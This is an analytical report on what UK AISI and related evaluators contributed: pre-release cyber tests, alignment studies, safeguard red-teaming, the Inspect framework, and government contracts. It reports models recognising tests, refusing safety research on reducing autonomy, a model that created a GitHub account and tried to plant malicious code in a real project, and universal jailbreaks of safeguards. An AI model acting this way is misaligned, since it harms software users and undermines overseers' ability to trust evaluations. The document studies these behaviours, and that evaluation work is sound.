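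Most of this did not depend on early access. If AISI had run the same tests on each model after release, it would have found nearly the same trends a little later. The work required money, stable private tests and the patience to repeat them for two years. METR had shown that a nonprofit can maintain such a series for software tasks with its time horizon measure. AISI's results in chemistry and biology were more distinctive, because the tests were private and some required laboratory work.

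### Testing a model that the public could not use

Early access mattered much more in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so independent researchers could no longer check the company's claims by waiting for a general release.

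UK AISI could compare Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms because it had run the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

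Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

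AISI later received a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A single test before release can therefore become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

These evaluations are the best evidence that early access produced knowledge that would otherwise have been missing. Another evaluator could have done similar work, but it would have needed an invitation from Anthropic and its own large set of private tests with results for older models.

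AISI also applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its previous estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the newer trend. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Without AISI, governments could have learned from METR that models were improving this quickly at software tasks, but they would have had less evidence that hacking ability was improving at a similar rate.

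### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AISI also tests how models tend to behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was asked to monitor or change another model, or sometimes itself. It could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

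If a model realises it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The researchers therefore copied the tools and format of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and asked models to tell simulated sessions from real ones that AISI staff had recorded while using it. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests.

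The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some sessions, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the already public Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with research they objected to, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. With reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

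AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This makes the GPT-5 result weaker, because a model that considered sabotage and rejected it could behave the same as one that never considered it. Even results based on full reasoning have a limit, because, as Souly and colleagues warn, a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

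In July 2026, AISI observed misbehaviour in a test it had designed to measure hacking skill. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI gave seven models internet access and disabled the filters that normally block cyber misuse. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

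In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put a range of models in similar situations and built a full simulation of the test. They concluded that Mythos 5 had not properly acted on evidence that its attack would harm real people. Before misbehaving in a simulation, however, a model may correctly say that nothing is real, which makes its behaviour in actual use hard to predict. The original incident gave AISI unusually direct evidence, but only because AISI's precautions had failed.

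### Finding holes in safeguards

Safeguard testing is the most direct way for a government's findings to make a product safer, because the developer can fix whatever the testers find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's protections for a wide range of harmful requests. By late 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested, though some models had become harder to break. Its experts needed ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Other recent systems were still easy to break.

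OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the institutes on these problems, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes the collaborations as voluntary and ongoing. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards because the institutes had found a universal jailbreak.

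These fixes are among the institutes' clearest contributions, because the developers had missed the flaws despite having a strong incentive to find them. Security firms or paid bug hunters might have found the same flaws later, but the institutes may still have prevented harm by finding them before an attacker did.

Developers don't always leave time for governments to check their fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with that model's safeguards before release. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own tests, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

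### Did METR and Apollo already have the same access?

If private evaluators had the same early access to unreleased models, the institutes may have added less than you would expect from the number of tests they ran. The table compares what developers and testers have disclosed about six models.

| Model | Government testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | AISI, with a near-final version | METR, on autonomy |
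| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both institutes | METR |
| o1, December 2024 | Both institutes, with a version that lacked some safeguards | Apollo, on scheming |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI, with two successive versions | A limited set of partners, for defensive work |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | AISI, with cyber misuse filters off | METR, on AI research |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None by AISI before release | METR, on AI research, for a system card shared with Fable 5.1 |

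Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes METR's role in the October 2024 tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic cited METR's finding that the model's ability to do AI research was well below that of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic cited METR again for the 5.1 models. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. METR thus had access to an Anthropic release during the 17 days when AISI received no new models.

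Governments did not have consistently better access than private evaluators. In 2026, METR saw internal models and private company information that went well beyond an ordinary pre-release test. But private evaluators mostly studied different subjects from the institutes, which put much of their effort into hacking, biology and safeguards. Without the institutes, developers would probably still have tested the same dangers, but they would have done more of the work in-house or through specialist contractors, leaving fewer outsiders able to compare results across companies.

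### What could only a state bring?

Governments know things about attackers that private evaluators don't. In 2024 UK AISI noted that assessing how a model might contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Published results that depended on such information are hard to find. AISI left its biology findings out of both joint reports and does not disclose the details of its most dangerous tests. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether classified knowledge made those tests much better than a developer's own.

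There is more public evidence for the value of security-cleared staff. In the o1 exercise, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts. They judged how realistic the challenges were and what the results implied for real attacks. Experts from two other American agencies helped with biology. METR could not easily have assembled that group. But the published hacking scores came from automatic scoring of public challenges, so the reviewers did not affect them.

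AISI's comparison of safeguards is the result most likely to have needed a neutral tester, because several competing companies had to let the same people attack their protections. A company might reasonably refuse to let a rival's contractor do that, but METR's inspections of four competitors show that a nonprofit can be neutral enough. A government can also have its own interests, as the White House showed when it asked American developers to hold models back from AISI.

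The state was probably more useful after the July 2026 incident. According to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI quickly brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US institute, GitHub and the models' developers. A private evaluator could have called the same organisations, but AISI already worked closely with two of them.

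These advantages affect who should build which tests. UK AISI proposed in 2024 to focus on severe risks where government has special expertise, such as threats to national security, and to avoid duplicating others' work. Under that rule, government would build tests for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while METR and Apollo would lead on autonomy and scheming. AISI has not followed the rule strictly, since it also tests for self-replication and sabotage. Some overlap is useful because it lets evaluators check each other's results. The case for government building a test is strongest when the test's contents are too dangerous to publish, because a small nonprofit would have to protect the same secrets with fewer resources.

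## What would evaluators have used if the UK had not released Inspect?

Evaluators could choose their own software, whereas they had no say in whether developers shared unreleased models with the British government. Some already had software that worked, so if they switched to Inspect, they must have expected to gain something. Their choices are therefore some of the better evidence of what the government contributed.

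AISI released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, as free, open-source software in May 2024. J.J. Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, built it during a sabbatical at AISI (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that Inspect was meant to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, "particularly within the public sector".

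### One test from start to finish

The guide to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect includes a capture-the-flag challenge like those in Cybench. The model has to search a computer for hidden text, called the flag.

The evaluator starts with a dataset. Each entry pairs an input with a target. Here, the input is a description of the challenge and the target is the correct flag. An entry can also include files that Inspect copies onto the computer the model will search.

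The next part, the solver, produces an answer. It can be a single call to the model for a quiz, but this test uses an agent loop, like the one ARC Evals ran partly by hand, that repeats until the model submits a flag. The evaluator gives the model two tools, one for typing commands and one for keeping a to-do list, and allows three attempts. A fuller version of the test also stops the model after 30 messages.

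The sandbox for this test is a container, which separates the model's commands from the rest of the evaluator's machine. Inspect also works with other sandboxes, so evaluators can choose one that suits the risk.

The scorer checks whether the model's submitted answer contains the right flag. It doesn't check how the model found the flag, but the evaluator can look for cheating in Inspect's log of the whole attempt, which opens in a web browser.

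The evaluator can repeat the test on another company's model by changing the model's name in one command. Inspect can connect to more than 20 model providers.

AISI did not invent these parts. Its contribution was to put them into one package, maintain it and give it away.

### What Apollo and METR gave up

Apollo Research spent about a year developing its own framework and used it to run tens of thousands of test samples. It then tried Inspect for three months and decided to build all its new evaluations in Inspect.

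Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives arguments for and against switching from Apollo's own framework to Inspect. The arguments against are that Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions and have to wait for someone else to add the features it wanted. Its own framework, for example, put more emphasis on type safety, which catches some programming mistakes before a test runs. A general tool would also be more complicated than one built for Apollo's work. Moving its existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

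On the other hand, Apollo wanted to stop solving problems that every evaluator had to solve, such as building secure sandboxes. It had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it hoped a common framework would also make methods easier to discuss. Inspect already had some features that Apollo lacked, including web browsing tools, and Apollo expected it to gain others that "would take us months to build ourselves".

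Support from Inspect's developers also mattered. Apollo often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and Allaire's team added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo was initially sceptical, but the trial convinced it that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. A free program without that support might not have persuaded Apollo to switch.

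METR had a more developed alternative, a platform called Vivaria that it built in 2023, before Inspect came out. METR's *Vivaria* describes it as a web application that ran agents on METR's tasks and let researchers inspect each action, comment on important moments and try again with a modified agent. METR has since stopped most new development of Vivaria and advises new projects to use Inspect. It had moved its own testing to Inspect by the time it published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks to its measure of how long AI can work.

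METR still had to build software after the move. Inspect runs tests, but an organisation that runs thousands of them needs computers to run them on and somewhere to store the results, so METR built Hawk. According to METR's *Hawk*, a researcher lists the tasks, agents and models, and Hawk sets up the isolated environments in the cloud, manages access to the models and collects the logs in a database.

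Without Inspect, Apollo and METR would at first have kept using their existing tools. METR had already produced its original time-horizon results on Vivaria. Apollo's framework had been good enough for a year of work, but Apollo would have had to spend months adding features or do without them.

The evidence that Inspect was useful to others is weaker than the evidence from the two organisations that abandoned tools they had built themselves. Husain wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok (xAI's model) had adopted Inspect, but a large developer might use it for public benchmarks and keep its own software for everything else. AISI also points to more than 240 people who have contributed code. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of open-source AI frameworks, warns that such counts give a quick bug fix the same weight as years of work.

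### Which free alternatives existed?

Evaluators who had no software of their own could have used other free tools. OpenAI had published a framework called Evals in March 2023, and the research group EleutherAI had an older one for running standard benchmarks. Both were better suited to question-and-answer tests than to testing agents that needed a secure computer to work on.

If AISI had not released Inspect, other evaluators might have settled on METR's Vivaria, which was probably the closest substitute because it was also open source. But METR was short of engineers, and helping outsiders would have taken its staff away from research. AISI could spare staff to answer outside users' questions, and this support was probably a large part of what the state contributed.

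Private money was also available for evaluation software. Promptfoo, founded in 2024, offers an open-source framework for testing the security of AI applications. It raised $18.4 million in July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform*, 2025). Its investors expected businesses to pay for security testing, so Promptfoo had less reason to build the tools that researchers studying scheming or self-replication need.

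Other general frameworks followed. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, lists Inspect alongside Harbor, which packages tests as containers with scripts that check the result, and AgentBeats, a platform for running and comparing agent tests. An adapter lets Inspect run Harbor's tests, so the two are not strictly alternatives. Most of the coding tests in the catalogue on the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* page now come from Harbor through this adapter.

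By 2026 evaluators would very probably have had a good free framework for testing agents even if AISI had released nothing, but in mid-2024 they had fewer options. Inspect's main effect was therefore probably to give them one sooner, which may have mattered most to people who were just starting. A new research group in 2024 could begin with a working sandbox and agent loop, whereas METR had spent part of 2023 building its own.

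### A shared collection on short contracts

A framework is of little use without tests to run on it. Researchers who create a benchmark often publish code that works on their own computers and then stop maintaining it. Inspect Evals is a collection of such benchmarks, rewritten to run on Inspect. It began in May 2024 as a handful of examples and officially launched that November as a joint project of AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the London organisation Arcadia Impact.

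*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains how the collection grew to more than 70 evaluations. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers spent five weeks rewriting benchmarks under a project manager. They then ran leading models on part of each benchmark and compared the scores with the published ones. They had to investigate any gap of more than five percentage points. Such gaps were fairly common, because the published results often left out details such as the exact model version. To save money, volunteers often tested only a random sample, so they could miss rare faults.

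Volunteers did some of the work even in the part of the project closest to the state. AISI paid for development and maintenance, while the private funder Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers.

Arcadia Impact had managed the collection under contract to AISI since January 2025, and by September it had delivered work worth about £110,000. The collection had grown to more than 90 evaluations, and the growing number of users and contributors made more work for the maintainers. Arcadia asked AISI to increase its capacity from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3.0. Instead, limits on AISI's budget and a new requirement to cover VAT reduced it to 1.2.

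The contract provided £53,000 for September to November, a tiny part of AISI's budget. Arcadia expected to have only about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review new code promptly. It asked private donors for $50,000 to cover the gap and got it. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over.

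The donations brought the budget for those three months to about £90,000, enough for roughly three full-time staff. AISI paid 59% of this and private donors 41%. Private donors could therefore replace some of the state's money quickly, at least when the sum was small. But they gave after they could see that the project worked and who was using it, so they might not have started it themselves.

Arcadia named METR, RAND and the US institute among those users. An AISI employee said the US institute had based its version of Cybench, the university benchmark of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. But the user testimonials that Arcadia published with its appeal came from five AISI staff, and the other three supporting statements came from people who had contributed code. AISI was clearly a keen user of the collection, but the testimonials are little evidence of how much outside organisations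 needed it.

Some users did not fully trust the shared collection either. In September 2025, six AISI staff and two US government staff gave Arcadia detailed feedback. They reported tests that crashed, faulty tools and cases where a model cheated without anyone noticing. Users therefore repeated quality checks themselves, which took up some of the time the collection should have saved them.

By May 2026 the Inspect Evals collection had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all working in one package. *About the Register* explains two of the difficulties. A benchmark should give the same results years later, but one that needs an old version of a software package can conflict with another that needs a newer version. Users also want thorough checks, while contributors want to publish without a long review.

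On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and add a short file to a register so that others can find it. Adding or updating one of these evaluations can no longer break another, and sharing is easier. But most quality checks now inform users without blocking submissions, so users have to judge more of the evaluations for themselves.

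Nonprofits have taken over much of the work that AISI started. By November 2026, the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintained the collection, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026). Allaire has founded another nonprofit, Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with AISI. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Meridian has also taken over Petri, Anthropic's tool for assessing how models behave. Inspect would probably survive if AISI left now. AISI's departure would have done more damage in 2024, when Inspect's lead developer worked there and few others knew the code.

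### The Engineering Playbook

In 2026 AISI published more of what it had learned about running tests on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* says that evaluation teams usually develop this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. The Playbook divides it into five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat and compare |
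| Isolate | Choosing a sandbox secure enough for the risk |
| Connect | Recording researchers' calls to AI companies' models and controlling the cost |
| Run | Giving researchers machines, data and computing power |
| Scale | Running the largest downloadable models on supercomputers |

AISI links to the code it has published and invites organisations to use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". The Playbook will probably help a new government institute more than it helps METR, which had already built Hawk to do part of the same job. The Playbook came out too late to explain much of the field's growth since 2023, and AISI has not yet reported who uses it.

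### How much engineering time did Inspect save?

Nobody has measured the engineering time that Inspect saved, but a rough estimate shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that N organisations use Inspect for two years. Without it, each would have spent b person-months building similar software and u person-months a year maintaining it. Other free frameworks would have met part of the need anyway, so only a fraction f of that work counts as a saving. Each organisation also spends m person-months switching to Inspect. The total saving is

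saved person-months = N × (f × (b + 2u) − m)

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations (N) | 4 | 10 |
| Person-months to build similar software (b) | 3 | 12 |
| Person-months of maintenance a year (u) | 1 | 6 |
| Share that other free frameworks would not have supplied (f) | 50% | 100% |
| Person-months to switch (m) | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total saving in person-months** | **6** | **235** |

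The four organisations in the low case are Apollo, METR, RAND and the US institute. The high case adds the three developers that Husain mentioned and three more that I assumed. Apollo's post supports "months" to build the missing features and "weeks" to switch. The other numbers are guesses, deliberately cautious in the low case and generous in the high case.

The low estimate equals a quarter of one engineer's time over the two years, and the high estimate equals the time of about ten engineers. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how much software each organisation would have built. Using the low figures for building and maintenance in the high estimate cuts the total from 235 to 45, while reducing the number of organisations to four cuts it only to 94.

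I think the lower half of this range is more likely. Most small organisations would have built something simple or borrowed Vivaria rather than spend a year building an equivalent of Inspect. Some would have run fewer or cruder tests, a loss to evaluation science that would not appear in an estimate of labour saved.

The formula also leaves out the work that went into Inspect. AISI would have paid for much of it anyway, because it needed software for its own tests. But outsiders contributed too. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a privately funded outside engineer reports eventually spending seven months on Inspect and related projects and making 56 accepted contributions. In the low case, that engineer alone put in more time than all four organisations saved.

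### Sharing and comparing results

Inspect lets organisations exchange tests, which would have some value even if the tool saved nobody any time. If ten evaluators each use a different format, 45 pairs may have to convert tests for each other. With a common format, each evaluator converts its tests only once. This benefit grows as more evaluators use the format, which is why Apollo wanted the rest of the field to choose Inspect too.

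Comparing models also becomes easier when evaluators keep the results for each question in the same form. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models question by question, instead of comparing only their average scores. If dᵢ is the difference between the models' scores on question i, the uncertainty in the average difference is

standard error = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √(number of questions)

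Suppose model A answers 240 of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 220, a difference of five percentage points. With only the two totals, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 ± 6.8 points, so the models may be equally good. If the evaluator can also see from the logs that the models disagreed on only 60 questions, with A right on 40 and B right on 20, the interval narrows to about 5 ± 3.8 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. This requires no further testing, provided that someone kept comparable records for both models.

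A shared tool can also spread mistakes. When Inspect uses a model to grade written answers, the model under test grades itself unless the evaluator picks another. Evaluators who overlook that setting may all get inflated scores. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection of tests could become a single point of failure, or lead evaluators to neglect abilities it doesn't cover. If METR, Apollo and AISI had kept separate software, they would have been less likely to share an error.

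Saving evaluators labour depended less on the state than making their results easier to compare. Any organisation can save others labour by publishing its code, but competitors will agree on a common tool only if they trust whoever runs it. A government institute that sold no models was a natural choice, though a nonprofit was also possible. Anthropic chose a nonprofit when it wanted Petri to be independent of any single AI company.

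### What happened when NIST asked its users

NIST, the agency that houses the US institute, faced a similar question about the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which it started in 1992 to improve the testing of search systems. TREC gave researchers large sets of documents, queries to run on them and judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. The first set had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest set in common use before TREC. Researchers could run their systems on the same material and compare the results at a yearly workshop.

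NIST later hired RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, to estimate the programme's value. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) first considered asking researchers what they would have spent without the programme, as earlier studies of NIST programmes had done. They dropped this approach because researchers found the question too hard. Many said they would have studied something else, and some companies might never have existed.

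RTI instead asked how much value TREC had contributed, using a method called a bidding game. The survey reminded respondents that without TREC they might have spent more time creating data or pursuing bad ideas. It then offered a figure and asked whether TREC had been worth at least that much. The figure was

offer = years of use × (membership fee + researchers × annual cost of each × P)

The membership fee was the price of joining an organisation that supplies language data, about $200,000 for a company or $20,000 for a university. P began at 50%, rose to 70% and then as high as 1,000% if the respondent said yes, and fell if the respondent said no. At RTI's figure of about $146,300 a year for each researcher, a company with ten researchers and five years of use would first see an offer of about $4.7 million.

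The survey received 404 responses, and RTI based its estimates on the 93 from people at American organisations. In 2009 dollars, these organisations reported benefits of $105 million. Adding an estimate for those that did not respond raised the total to $153 million. One passage of the report says TREC cost $41.7 million to run, but the report's yearly figures add up to about $29 million, which matches the estimate of public support in Link, Rowe and Wood (2011). After discounting benefits and costs at 7% a year, RTI concluded that each dollar spent had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

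These figures depend on the respondents' opinions. RTI acknowledged that many people probably answered because they had benefited from TREC, and that the first offer in a bidding game can influence the final answer. RTI also assumed that nobody would have created a similar programme, although its interviews suggested that another government agency might eventually have done so. That assumption raises the result, as the 100% does in the high estimate for Inspect.

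The assumption was more reasonable for TREC. RTI found that no other organisation was working on the problem in the early 1990s, while Inspect had free alternatives from the start and gained more within two years. TREC had also been running for 18 years when RTI assessed it, so researchers had had time to build products and careers on it. It would therefore be a mistake to apply TREC's benefit-cost ratio to Inspect.

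RTI's interviews are more useful than its ratio, because companies and universities described different alternatives. Many companies said they would have spent whatever it took to get the same quality on the same schedule. Universities did not have the money, so they would have wasted time on worse data and repeated other people's failures. AI evaluators may differ in the same way. Anthropic and Google could easily pay for their own versions of Inspect, so the release mainly saved them money. A doctoral student or a new nonprofit might have had to give up on agentic tests or wait until someone else released a suitable tool.

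A survey could check this by asking Inspect's users what software they used before, what they would use if Inspect disappeared, and which of their published tests they would have dropped without it. It should also include people who tried Inspect and rejected it, whom RTI's approach would tend to miss. The survey would have to be repeated, because a public tool can become less important over time. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search, but told RTI that it mattered less for web search from the early 2000s, when its document sets fell behind those of the search companies.

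## Did government contracts, grants and jobs create evaluators or move them?

AISI can share Inspect with other evaluators without taking it away from anyone, but hiring people can take them away from other evaluation work. If AISI pays a security firm to write a test of hacking skill, the field gains a test only if the firm wouldn't otherwise have written a similar one, as it might have for OpenAI. Likewise, a researcher who joins AISI might otherwise have joined METR.

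The supply of evaluators seems to have grown quickly. In February 2024 the UK government hired Pattern Labs, a young American company, for cyber evaluation work after receiving one bid. According to DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), no other company could do the work. In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research charity, beat 17 other bidders to a £5 million contract to evaluate hacking and autonomy. Small and medium-sized firms made 13 of the 18 bids, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

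### What AISI bought

AISI bought these services through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI was part of DSIT until 2026, when a minister announced that it would join the Prime Minister's office, as Computer Weekly reported. The table lists 17 contracts for evaluations and closely related work, taken from official notices on the government websites Find a Tender and Contracts Finder. Where DSIT later raised a contract's value, the table gives both amounts.

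| Supplier | Task | Value | Bids | Notice and award date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations, first phase | £164,700 | Not stated | DSIT, July 2023 |
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | 1 | DSIT, September 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations, second phase | £406,100 | No competition | DSIT, September 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safety guardrails | £255,600 | Direct award | Contracts Finder, January 2024 |
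| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | £155,012, later £232,518 | Direct award | DSIT, January 2024 |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations in which models use tools | £235,084 | 1 | DSIT, January 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | 1 | DSIT, early 2024 |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | 4 | DSIT, July 2024 |
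| Pattern Labs | New attacks on safeguards, and defences | £459,875 | Not stated | DSIT, September 2024 |
| Faculty | Mapping models' safeguards | £298,630 | Not stated | DSIT, October 2024 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | Not stated | DSIT, October 2024 |
| Capgemini | "Strategic Business Partner" | £1,875,000 | Not stated | DSIT, December 2024 |
| RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | Not stated | DSIT, January 2025 |
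| Deloitte | Chemistry benchmarks and help with uplift studies | £950,000 | 3 | DSIT, February 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5,000,000 | 18 | DSIT, July 2025 |
| Prolific | Participants for human studies | £5,000,000 | 2 | DSIT, August 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | 1 | DSIT, October 2025 |

The awards total about £19.1 million, counting the higher amount where an award has two. The two contracts from summer 2025 account for more than half of that.

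These figures are awards or ceilings, and actual spending may have differed. For example, DSIT advertised the evaluation fund at up to £5.3 million but awarded £2.3 million. It first estimated the Rethink Priorities UK contract at £2.5 million, then awarded twice as much, with no explanation in the notice.

The list also omits the much smaller contract for maintaining Inspect Evals and two organisations that the taskforce hired in October 2023, Advai and Gryphon Scientific. North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) lists both organisations.

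It is also unclear who did some of the work. Smarter Society administered the fund, so much of the £2.3 million was presumably meant for evaluators whom the notice does not name. AISI wanted the fund to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", but DSIT did not say how many evaluations it expected.

### Did the suppliers already exist?

Nearly all the suppliers existed before AISI or its predecessor became a customer. Trail of Bits had been a security firm since 2012. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. Faculty had sold AI services to companies and government departments for years. Deloitte, Capgemini and RAND are decades old, and Prolific already recruited study participants for universities and companies.

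DSIT's reasons for not holding competitions also suggest that the skills already existed. It stated that only Faculty could supply the research it wanted. It made the same claim about FutureHouse and Pattern Labs and, in a notice on Find a Tender, about Trail of Bits for the second phase of its work. Officials had a reason to exaggerate, because a competition would have delayed urgent work. Trail of Bits may also have become uniquely qualified for the second phase partly by doing the first. Still, if DSIT believed that only one company could do a job, it was probably not creating that company's expertise.

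The early contracts were also too short to pay for much hiring. Trail of Bits had four weeks for the first phase of its cyber work and six for the second, while Rethink Priorities and Pattern Labs had about twelve weeks each, including extensions. A firm with four weeks of guaranteed work will usually reassign people it already employs. Those people may have come from ordinary security work, in which case the evaluation field gained staff even though the firm did not grow.

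Pattern Labs is the most interesting case because it was so new. PublicTechnology reported that the company was still "operating in stealth mode" when it won its second contract in September 2024. For that contract, a Pattern Labs team devised attacks on models and met an AISI researcher every week. On its website, the company was already seeking AI developers as customers, promising them confidence that nobody was misusing or stealing their work.

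In September 2025 the company, by then called Irregular, announced $80 million in private investment, about 80 times the combined value of its two AISI contracts. AISI therefore did not create most of the demand for the company's services, although having a government customer may have helped it win the trust of investors and developers when it was little known.

FutureHouse and Rethink Priorities had mainly worked on things other than evaluation, so their contracts may have drawn them into the field. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology research, launched with philanthropic money only a few months before its contract. Rethink Priorities studied subjects such as animal welfare and how charities should spend their money. But it also hosted Apollo Research when Apollo was starting out, so its January 2024 contract may instead have paid for the work of an existing evaluator. There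 is no way to tell from the contract notice.

An acquisition can also move expertise from one company to another without adding to it. Deloitte bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2024, after Gryphon had begun working for the taskforce. Deloitte's later contracts for chemistry and biology may have paid partly for people who had already worked on these problems for the government at Gryphon.

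### Did AISI create a market?

AISI was trying to create a market for safety research. In the notice for Capgemini's contract, DSIT wrote that the institute wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". Offering contracts can do this even among companies that don't win them, because the chance of winning gives them a reason to learn the work.

The rise from one bid to 18 fits that account but overstates the change. A department that approaches only one supplier gets at most one bid, however many others could do the work. A £5 million contract also attracts general consultancies, which may plan to hire specialists only if they win. The two Deloitte contracts are a fairer comparison because both were open to other bidders and covered similar subjects. The first attracted four bids in July 2024 and the second attracted three in February 2025, so the number of companies able or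 willing to do chemistry and biology evaluations does not seem to have grown in those seven months.

Suppliers need steady demand before they can hire long-term staff. In January 2025, DSIT announced plans for a group of approved suppliers covering nine fields, including autonomous systems, persuasion and criminal misuse. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) valued the arrangement at £19.5 million over three years. The department said it was not obliged to go ahead, so a careful company would not have hired based on the announcement alone.

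### Grants, bounties and other governments' contracts

Grants are better suited than short contracts to bringing new people into a field, because a university can use a grant to train a doctoral student or support a project that has no customer. In March 2025 the UK government opened the AISI Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme for research on AI security. DSIT (2025) gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000. If that applies to each grant, the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. The fund covers new AI tools and ways to reduce risks as well as evaluations. AISI now advertises more than £15 million in grants, mainly for research into solutions, so not all of that money counts as spending on evaluation.

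AISI also opened a bounty programme in November 2024 for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. A bounty lets an institute buy from people it has never heard of, including individuals who could not bid for a government contract. Bounties can still attract existing evaluators, since they can produce a usable test most quickly. The £2.3 million evaluation fund, which started a few weeks earlier, may have paid for the bounties, but DSIT's notice does not mention them.

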